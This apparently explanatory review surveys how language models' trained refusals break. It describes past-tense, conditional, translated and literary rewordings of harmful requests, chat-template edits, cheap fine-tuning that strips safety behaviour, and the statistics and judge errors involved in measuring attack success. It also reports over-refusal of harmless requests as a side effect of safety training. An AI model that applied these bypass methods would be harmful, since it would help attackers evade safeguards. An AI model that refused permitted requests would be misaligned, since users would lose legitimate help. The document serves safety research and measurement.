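# How easily trained safety behaviour in language models breaks under changes of wording, language and fine-tuning

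## What safety training does and how its robustness is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or making a weapon, and to follow stated values. To test how well this behaviour holds, researchers apply a perturbation, which is a change to the input or to the model's weights that should not change the right response to a harmful request. Examples include putting a request in the past tense instead of the present, translating it, or training the model a little more on unrelated data. If the model refuses the original request but complies after the perturbation, its refusal depended at least partly on something other than the harm in the request, or on chance.

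### From next-word prediction to refusal

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text, but nothing in the procedure makes it answer a question or decline one. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between this objective and the aim of a helpful, truthful and harmless assistant. Developers try to close this gap in two further stages.

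In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the language model to reproduce good answers to example requests. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, described the classic version. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

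*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes building safety pairs from a model's own answers. The model answers each harmful request several times. If the samples include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the "chosen" half of the pair and the unsafe answer the "rejected" half. The training mix also includes benign requests and general instruction data. Without the general data, short task requests would appear almost only with refusals, and a model might learn to refuse requests because they are short.

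Developers teach honesty or fairness the same way, through example answers that show it. They don't write a rule into the network, so the model learns whatever pattern fits the examples, which are a small share of its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the post-training mix of Olmo 3, an open model family from the research institute Ai2. The mix contains 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and about 150,000 preference pairs. Two of its safety datasets, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, supply about 61,000 of the examples (roughly 3%) and 14,600 of the pairs (roughly 10%).

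Companies also put safeguard classifiers around their models. These are separate systems that screen inputs or outputs and are not part of the model's trained behaviour. When researchers send a request through a company's interface and get a refusal, they often cannot tell whether the model or a classifier produced it. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models this way in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, without knowing the guardrail settings. Their figures describe what a user of the product encounters, which suits questions about misuse but makes the effect of training harder to isolate. Researchers who run downloadable models on their own machines avoid this problem, but they have to leave out most of the strongest systems.

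### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual account of why safety training fails. It defines a jailbreak as a modified prompt that gets an on-topic answer to a request the model has learned to refuse, and it traces jailbreaks to two causes.

One way safety training can fail is through competing objectives. Training rewards a model for producing plausible text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, the model may follow a harmless-looking instruction about the form of its answer, which then makes a refusal an implausible continuation. Wei and colleagues point out that the training objective itself contains this trade-off, since InstructGPT's includes terms that keep the model close to its pretrained state. In their test on GPT-4, a set of style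 rules that made refusals awkward raised the share of unsafe answers from 3% to 25%. With the rules reversed, the share was zero.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Pretraining text is far larger and more varied than safety data, so a model can often understand requests in forms it has never seen refused. GPT-4 had gained the ability to read a common text encoding through scale, and it gave unsafe answers to 34% of encoded requests in one version of the test. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, mainly because it could not understand the input. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem as overfitting, in which safety training fits the patterns in its limited data too closely.

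Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). GPT-4 answered 3% of them when asked plainly and Claude answered none, but for every request at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Both models are long out of date, but the two categories of weakness, conflicting objectives and gaps in generalisation, are still in general use. The evidence for them was indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not see the models' weights or training data. The categories also overlap. Galisai and colleagues designed their rewritten prompts to exploit both weaknesses at once, so a success with such a prompt does not show which one caused it. The distinction matters for repair because more varied safety data could narrow a generalisation gap, but no amount of added data would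 remove a conflict between objectives.

### Rates, and what repeated attempts do to them

Six measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | The share of requests that a model declines to answer |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | The share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged unsafe |
| ASR@k | The share of harmful requests that receive at least one unsafe answer in k attempts |
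| Over-refusal | Refusal of a harmless request |
| Flip rate | The share of items on which the model's decision changes after a perturbation |
| Noise floor | The flip rate when the identical prompt is simply run again |

On harmful requests, the refusal rate and the attack success rate (ASR) may not add up to 100%. In the encoding test, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 6% of the requests and complied with 3%, and its answers to the other 91% were unclear. An ASR near zero can therefore mean that the model did not understand the requests.

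A high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses harmless prompts. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless control prompt in the same role-play framing. To catch this problem, Ai2 measures both resistance to harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones in *Olmo 3* (2025). Over three stages of training, the share of adversarial harmful prompts that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model resisted rose from 23.4% to 27.5% and then 39.0%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered stayed near 99%. One of the comparison models, OpenThinker3 7B, answered 99.2% of the harmless prompts but resisted only 0.3% of the harmful ones, so it would have looked excellent if Ai2 had scored only the harmless prompts.

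ASR also depends on how often the attacker may try. Suppose a request draws an unsafe answer with probability p each time. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 10 this gives 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 50 attempts it gives 92%.

The formula holds for a single prompt, but a test set mixes prompts with different values of p. If half the prompts have p = 10% and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 5%, but ten attempts now break only 33% of the set, and no number of attempts breaks more than half. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a similar pattern in data on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. For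 most of the models, the average success rate over all prompts approached 100% much more slowly, because a small group of prompts had a very small p.

So an attack that ranks higher after one attempt may not stay ahead after more. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, and the one that was behind at the first attempt led by the fifteenth. They also predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per prompt by fitting a distribution to the values of p. The average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

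Published comparisons of attacks often ignore differences in how success was measured. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a well-known result in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack had 392 tries per prompt, while the older one had a single try. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high randomness setting and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

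Researchers also need to check whether the prompts are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts on political activities in that earlier study's set of 160 "harmful" prompts. They found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule. When a model answers a prompt that breaks no rule, the answer still adds to the ASR, even though the model did nothing wrong.

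### Judge models and their errors

Measuring robustness requires deciding whether each answer is unsafe. Wei and colleagues labelled some 5,500 answers by hand, but this is impractical for larger studies. An old shortcut is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this method overestimates ASR, as one would expect if refusals in unusual words are counted as successes. Most recent work uses a judge model, a language model that labels answers as safe, unsafe or refused.

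A judge can miss unsafe answers and it can flag safe ones. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reading for one attempt is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both give unsafe answers 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A judge that catches 76% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones would produce the first figure, and one with rates of 90% and 30% would produce the second. The systems look different only because the judge errs differently on their outputs. The same problem can affect perturbation studies, because a change of wording or language that alters the style of the answers may also alter the judge's error rates.

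*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests automatic judges against human labels, using 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful after five attacks on four open models. People found 1,437 of them harmful, about 22% (the paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages). Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, did little better than chance. Even when judges agreed, they were sometimes all wrong. Judges would do better on ordinary output, because it includes easy refusals that this sample left out. But the attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from the answers a judge flags.

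Repeated sampling makes a judge's false positives more likely to inflate the attack success rate (ASR). If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, then 100 attempts on a prompt that never yields a harmful answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one false "success". In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported ASR, which draws up to 10,000 samples per request, had the lowest after correction for false positives. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting the attack as successful. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that a judge's robustness also varies strongly with the underlying model and its prompt template.

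### The same prompt, run again

A model's response to the same prompt can vary between runs because the model normally samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is, and a seed fixes the particular draws. In *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, Larsen (2026) measured how this randomness affects refusal. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each, which produced 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as refusal, partial answer or compliance.

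Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs, though a single deviating run was enough for a prompt to count. On 7% to 12% of prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, which is a better guide to how many decisions were really uncertain. Some of the instability came from the middle label, partial answers. When Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%; when he merged them with compliance, it fell to 17.8%. A closer look at Llama 3.1 8B found that responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied. Responses seem to vary most when it is unclear whether the request is harmful at all.

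For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority of the 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts. An overall refusal rate can still be roughly accurate despite this variation, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a flip rate is inflated because every chance change counts as a flip. An experimenter who runs the original and the reworded prompt once each, and finds that 10% of decisions changed, has not yet shown that the rewording had an effect.

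The comparison needs a noise floor, which is how often the label changes when the same prompt is run again. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token and should in principle repeat itself, but Larsen found different labels across five runs on 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts. At temperature 1 the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Small numerical differences in the hardware probably explain part of the variation at temperature 0, and the judge explains some of the rest. For Qwen 2.5 7B, at least 9 of the 81 flips occurred because the judge gave identical answers different labels. Five runs give more chances for a flip than two, so each study has to measure its own floor with its own number of runs. Larsen tested no large or closed model and had no human labels, and it is still unknown how stable today's leading systems are under the same test.

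Training also involves randomness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeatedly applies Ai2's published recipe for a one-billion-parameter model, using the same data but different random seeds, and reports that the resulting models break on different jailbreaks. A weakness in one released model may therefore come from that training run rather than from the recipe.

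### Four meanings of "deep" alignment

Writers use "deep" and "shallow" safety training in different senses. Often, deep training means that the model refuses a harmful request however someone phrases it. Galisai and colleagues found an attack success rate of 3.84% on direct requests and about 55% when the same requests were rewritten as literary or scholarly exercises. The rate for rewritten requests ranged from 17% for Anthropic's models to over 65% for those of several other providers. Three judge models voted on each answer, and humans reviewed doubtful cases, but agreement among judges protects against scoring errors less than it appears to.

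A second meaning is whether the model's refusal depends on an internal recognition of harm. Counting refusals cannot establish this, because a model might internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This could happen, for instance, if training had mainly changed the first few tokens of its answers, which is called shallow safety alignment.

Calling safety behaviour deep can also mean that it resists further training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten adversarial examples for less than $0.20, and afterwards it answered nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a model could refuse harmful requests in every wording and language and still lose that behaviour after an afternoon of fine-tuning.

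The broadest meaning is generality across values, which is whether a model that has learned to refuse certain categories of request is also honest, consistent in its moral judgements and careful in situations unlike any in its training examples. Refusal rate and ASR measure only a small part of this, so a model could do well on both and still mislead its users.

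## Experiments that reword the same request

To test whether a refusal depends on the harm in a request, researchers can take a set of harmful requests, write each one in a second form, send both versions to the model and compare its decisions pair by pair. Both versions ask for the same thing, so differences in how harmful the requests are cannot explain the result. If the decisions differ more often than noise would explain, the change of form caused the difference.

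Comparing a model's responses to a request and a reworded version isolates the effect of form only if nothing else changed. A rewrite can soften a request until it has a harmless answer, and giving that answer is not a safety failure. The same judge should score both versions, and each should get the same number of attempts. Harmless requests should go through the same rewrites, to show whether a form hides harm or makes the model answer more requests of every kind. Few studies meet all of these conditions, and even their results cover only the forms they tested.

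### Format: one added space

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software places it in a chat template, a frame of labels and markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) report discovering by accident that adding one space to the end of this template could undo refusals. They sent 100 harmful requests to eight open models with and without the space. The share of answers containing no refusal rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna 7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM 6B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral 7B. Llama 2 7B stayed at 0%, and Llama 3 8B rose from 0% to 3%.

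Lin and colleagues explain this by the way software splits text into tokens. The software usually joins a space to the word that follows, so a lone space is rare in training data. In 10,000 samples of web text, they found that a lone space came most often before a number. With the added space, many of the models began their answers with a number, as if starting a list, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this took the place of a refusal. The space hardly changed the next-token predictions of the two Llama models, which kept refusing.

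In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) altered the template more heavily and tested models on 520 harmful requests. When the template's markers were missing, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 50% for Llama 3 8B and from 6% to 77% for GPT-3.5. Replacing the template with that of another model, Vicuna, raised the rate to 78% for GPT-3.5 but left it below 2% for Llama 3 8B and lowered it from 23% to 5% for Mistral 7B, so an unfamiliar template does not always weaken refusal. Training the models against such attacks helped, but it considerably reduced their general performance.

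The scoring method made a large difference here. For Vicuna with the markers missing, a judge model rated 40% of the answers harmful, while a search for refusal phrases found none in 91%. Lin and colleagues relied on a phrase search. They checked 80 answers by hand and found 74 labelled correctly, but also noticed that added characters other than the space often produced gibberish, which a phrase search counts as a success.

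All of these models are out of date, and people using a company's chat window usually cannot edit the template. The two studies matter mainly because the wording of the harmful request stayed the same, so nothing about its meaning could have misled the models.

Small changes of form also affect language models on tasks unrelated to safety. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, padding and paraphrases to ordinary ability tests. On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging change at the level of words or characters lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The paraphrases lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 5.7 for GPT-5. The apparent weakness of refusal may therefore be partly a general property of language models that carries over to safety-trained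 behaviour.

### Tense: from 1% to 88%

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, made a small change to the wording of harmful requests. They took 100 requests from the public test set JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one 20 times as a question about how people did the thing in the past. The attack succeeded if a GPT-4 judge found at least one of the 20 answers unsafe. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, gave unsafe answers to 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the past-tense versions. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B, which ran with a system prompt urging caution.

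The 88% is an ASR@20, which counts a request as broken if at least one of 20 attempts succeeds, while the 1% comes from asking once. Twenty independent attempts with only a 10% chance of success each would also give 88% (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). The 88% alone therefore doesn't show whether the past tense makes an unsafe answer likely on every try or merely possible. Repetition would also make direct requests more successful, since 20 attempts at 1% each would break up to 18% of them.

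A single past-tense attempt on GPT-4o succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 1% for the original wording, so rewriting had a large effect even without repeated attempts. The measured effect also depended on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, ASR@20 was 65% instead of 88% for GPT-4o, and 25% instead of 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Future-tense rewrites worked less well, with success rates of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that the models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Treating them that way is somewhat reasonable, since many questions about how people committed a crime in the past are legitimate, but a model goes wrong when its answer includes details it would have withheld from a direct request.

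The success rate also varied with the subject of the request. For most models, it was close to 100% for hacking, fraud and economic harm, and lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Requests in the second group often contain conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

Rewording requests in the past tense also worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The ASR@20 was 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, although many of the answers were general and less useful to an attacker. The change of tense also weakened the input filter that OpenAI had placed in front of these models. The filter blocked 78% of direct requests on average but only 27% of past-tense ones.

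Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether fine-tuning could teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests reworded in the past tense. They trained it on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They then tested the fine-tuned models on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

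| Refusals in the training mix | ASR@20 in the past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The test requests were new to the model, so it had learned to refuse past-tense requests in general rather than memorising the examples. Its original training had not carried over from the present tense to the past, a clear case of mismatched generalisation. However, at the 5% setting, the model also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests.

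### Grammar: conditional sentences do worst

Rewriting a command in the past tense also turns it into a question. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes in *Mood Matters*. They took the same 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, and had Llama 3.3 70B write seven other forms of each. Four were questions, in the present, past and future tense and in the passive voice. The others were a statement, a conditional sentence and a nominalised version, which replaces the main verb with a noun. For a harmless command such as "Explain how to bake bread", a conditional version might be "If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they go about it?"

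The experiment covered 16 open models from eight families, including Llama, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every form, including commands, got ten attempts, so the comparison avoids the imbalance of the past-tense study. Conditional sentences had the highest ASR@10 in all 16 models. They exceeded commands by 15 points in Tulu 3 70B, the most stable model, and by 71 points in Apertus 8B, the least stable. Larger models were not reliably more stable, and in the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families the larger model had the bigger gap.

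Picking the worst of several forms after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the gap, because which form comes last depends partly on chance. Klerings and colleagues allowed for this by choosing the worst form afresh in each of 10,000 resamples of the prompts, and the gap remained for every model. Chance is also unlikely to explain why the same form came last 16 times. Their judge model, WildGuard, agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 120 answers. In nine of the ten disagreements, it labelled an answer a refusal when a person had labelled it compliance, so the true compliance rates may be somewhat higher.

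Allowing ten attempts magnifies the differences. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model that Klerings and colleagues examined more closely, the gap was 60 points with ten sampled answers and 24 points with a single deterministic one. With a single answer, the model refused all 100 commands but answered 11 of the present-tense questions and 17 of the past-tense ones, so turning the command into a question accounted for 11 points and the past tense for another 6. It answered 24 of the conditional sentences, 21 of the nominalised requests and only 2 of the statements.

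The conditional form also reduced refusals of harmless requests that sound suspicious. Gemma 2 2B refused 25 of 100 such requests when they were phrased as commands and 8 when they were phrased as conditionals. The conditional form therefore made the model more likely to answer borderline requests, whether harmful or harmless. A developer who measured only over-refusal would have counted the change as an improvement.

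Klerings and colleagues then tested whether the models fail to recognise harm in requests with unfamiliar grammar. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to separate harmful commands from harmless ones, and tested it on the other grammatical forms. Its accuracy was about 70% throughout. They conclude that the models still recognise harm after the rewording, though a classifier this inaccurate could miss some loss of recognition.

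They also found an internal feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused all 97 of the reworded harmful requests that it had answered before. Strengthening randomly chosen features made it refuse 18% of them on average. Weakening the feature while the model read harmful commands produced harmful answers in only 8% of cases. Command form is therefore one factor in this model's refusals, and apparent harm is another. Three other models refused almost no everyday commands on plainly innocent subjects, so the form seems to matter only when the content already looks suspect.

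The training data is a likely source. In Olmo 3's published post-training data, 81% to 87% of prompts end in a command, depending on the stage, and the other two collections that Klerings and colleagues examined also lean towards commands. They tested the connection by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B three times, once with no safety examples, once with safety examples phrased as commands, and once with safety examples in mixed grammatical forms. In the last two runs, safety examples made up 1% of the data. The table gives the ASR@10 for each form of request.

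| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

After safety training on commands alone, harmful requests phrased as commands never succeeded, but those phrased as conditional sentences still succeeded 85% of the time, down from 90%. This is strong evidence that the grammar of the safety examples affects what a model refuses. Training on a mix of forms cut the conditional rate to 8%, which Klerings and colleagues present in their introduction as a fall in the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%. But the rate for commands rose from 0% to 23%, so the worst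 case across all forms fell only to 23%. The researchers suspect that the model now saw too few refused commands in a dataset where most other commands were answered. They used only a tenth of the fine-tuning data and no preference training, and they offer the experiment as a test of the cause, not as a remedy.

Mixing commands and questions in the safety examples may also not be enough to prevent the gap. The safety portions of the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 data are more evenly divided between the two forms than the rest of the data, yet both model families showed the gap.

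Klerings and colleagues also tested two existing defences. The first counters shallow safety alignment by training a model to return to refusing after it has begun a harmful answer. On Gemma 2 9B, it narrowed the gap between commands and the worst form only from 25 points to 19. A model can evidently learn to recover mid-answer and still be sensitive to the grammar of the request. The second defence, called circuit breakers, scrambles a model's internal processing when it detects harm. It fired reliably on harmful commands, but most of the other forms drew an ordinary refusal instead. It also increased refusals of harmless requests. Klerings and colleagues count this as a failure to remove the sensitivity. Since harmful requests in other forms still mostly ended in refusal, the result is better evidence of uneven processing than of unsafe answers.

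### Paraphrase and indirect wording: small averages, many reversals

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They tested five commercial-scale models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model 370 harmful requests in the original English wording and in four other forms: a paraphrase made by machine-translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, the English sentence with some phrases put into Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question written by DeepSeek-V3.

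Zhou and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly than most studies do. They fixed the wording in advance, so every model received identical text. If the tested models had reworded the requests themselves, the results would have mixed how readily they rephrase a harmful request with how readily they answer one. A Claude model, whose developer had no models in the test, judged the answers. Its judgments closely matched a human annotator's on 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature 0.

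The researchers compared every rewritten form with the original in every model, which made 20 comparisons. For each, they tested whether the requests whose outcome changed had moved mostly in one direction. After a correction for running 20 tests, six differences were significant, and all but one were reductions in unsafe answers. For example, indirect wording lowered DeepSeek-V3's share of unsafe answers from 18.9% to 6.8%. The one significant increase was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where the answers to 24 requests became unsafe and the answers to 2 became safe. The tests could reliably detect only lopsided changes, so smaller average effects may have gone unnoticed.

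Responses to individual requests changed much more across rewordings than the averages did, as the next table shows. A request counts as newly unsafe if the model responded safely to the original wording but unsafely to at least one rewrite. For the last column, Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts in the same way and counted those that the model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one rewrite.

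| Model | Unsafe, original wording | Unsafe, worst single form | Unsafe in at least one of five forms | Newly unsafe | Harmless, newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

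All four rewrites lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rate of unsafe answers, but for 13% of the requests, the answer changed from safe to unsafe in at least one rewrite. A developer who tested only one of the rewrites would have concluded that rewording makes this model safer. On average across the models, testing one form of each request found about 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, including the original, and testing three forms found 85%. These percentages would change with a different set of forms.

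Random variation could produce the same pattern, since five answers give more chances of failure than one. Zhou and colleagues therefore sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, and none of the 370 requests newly produced an unsafe answer. Larsen found more random variation in small open models, though he also counted switches to and from partial answers. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the largest effect.

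Rewording led to new refusals of harmless prompts about as often as it led to new unsafe answers, and considerably more often for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The two sets of prompts covered different topics, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Still, rewording seems to make the models less consistent about what they refuse, rather than only making them more likely to give unsafe answers.

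The rewrites also sometimes lost the original intent. The judge found it in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions but in only 82% of the indirect questions. Excluding the rewrites that lost it made little difference, lowering the share for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the fourth column from 27.8% to 25.9%. Three of the four rewriting methods used the same machine-translation software, so the study covers less variety than you would expect from the number of forms.

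Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested more variations of each request. He wrote roughly 65 requests for malicious software or related text, all of which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and tried 25 variations of each. The variations assigned the model a role, changed the scope or level of detail, added limits, or made the request conditional or more abstract. Both models refused over 94% of the variations, but GPT-4o failed to refuse at least one variation for 27.7% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 for 31.8%.

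The failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. GPT-4o failed on 4.4% of the variations. If every request had carried that same risk, at least one of its 25 variations would have succeeded for about 67% of requests. The actual figure was less than half of that. What the request asked for mattered more than how Heverin phrased it. Variations on requests for ransom notes succeeded 16% of the time with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while those asking for working malware code never succeeded.

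Heverin's figures probably overstate the effect of wording. He selected requests that the models had refused once, so any chance variation in their responses could appear only as a failure. He describes no reruns of the identical prompts, which would have shown how much chance contributed. Some of the reworded requests also asked for less than the original, such as a high-level description, which a model may reasonably provide.

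### Genre: literary and scholarly disguises

The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* builds on *Adversarial Poetry* (2025), in which the same research group rewrote harmful requests as verse and reported high success rates with a single automated rewrite. For the new benchmark, Galisai and colleagues took requests from AILuminate, a public safety test, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles. The success rate was 3.84% for the direct requests, while for the rewrites it ranged from 36.8% with a stream-of-consciousness memoir to about 65% with a mock theological debate.

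Results varied more between the 31 models than between styles. The rate on rewritten requests was 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It also varied widely among OpenAI's models, from 22.5% for GPT-5.4 mini to 30.2% for the larger GPT-5.4 and 55.6% for the downloadable gpt-oss-120b. Most of the models had looked safe on direct requests, so there had been little sign of how much they would differ on rewritten ones.

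On requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers, while 90.7% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers were unsafe. Either training or a safeguard classifier could explain the difference. Either way, this kind of disguise does not work on every system.

The experiment does not show that style caused the whole increase, because each rewrite also gives the model an analytic task, such as interpreting a text or settling a debate, and a proper answer to that task contains the harmful information. Separating the two effects would require testing the analytic task with the request in plain words, and the literary style with no task attached. Galisai and colleagues report neither test, and they do not measure how often the rewrites kept the original intent.

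The scoring may also have increased the number of answers counted as unsafe. Galisai and colleagues told their judge models to mark doubtful answers as unsafe, and an essay about an obscure text leaves more room for doubt than a flat refusal. All three judges were also among the models tested.

The paper has some small inconsistencies, but none could account for a gap of about 50 points between rewritten and direct requests. The rate for rewritten requests is 55.14% in the text but 55.75% overall in the summary table, so the gap is given as 51.3 points in one place and 51.9 in another. MiniMax M2.7 appears in the results but is missing from the list of tested models, while GPT-5.4 nano is listed but has no results.

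### Average effect, worst case and instability

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different quantities. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests in their original wording, and to a different 10 after they are reworded. The average effect of rewording is zero, but the model's behaviour has changed on 20 requests, and an attacker who tries both versions gets 20 unsafe answers.

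To state this exactly, let y(i, f) equal 1 if request i in form f draws an unsafe answer, and 0 if it does not, with f = 0 for the original wording. Three quantities follow:

- Average effect of form f: the mean over all requests of y(i, f) − y(i, 0)
- Flip rate for form f: the share of requests for which y(i, f) differs from y(i, 0)
- Worst case over all forms: the share of requests for which y(i, f) = 1 in at least one form

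The worst case defined this way can never be lower than the rate for the most dangerous single form, and it can never fall as researchers add forms. It means little without a noise floor and a count of the forms tried. Klerings and colleagues instead use "worst case" to mean the rate for the single most dangerous form, with ten attempts per request. The past-tense study reports one form with 20 attempts. The large figures in both studies combine a real average effect with the gain from repeated attempts. Zhou and colleagues took one answer per prompt and found small average effects alongside many individual reversals, but the same model could produce both patterns.

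One conflict remains. Klerings and colleagues found that conditional sentences were the most dangerous form in all 16 open models they tested. Zhou and colleagues found that indirect and hypothetical questions lowered the rate of unsafe answers in three of the five models they tested and raised it by less than a percentage point in the other two. The studies had no models in common and used different sentences.

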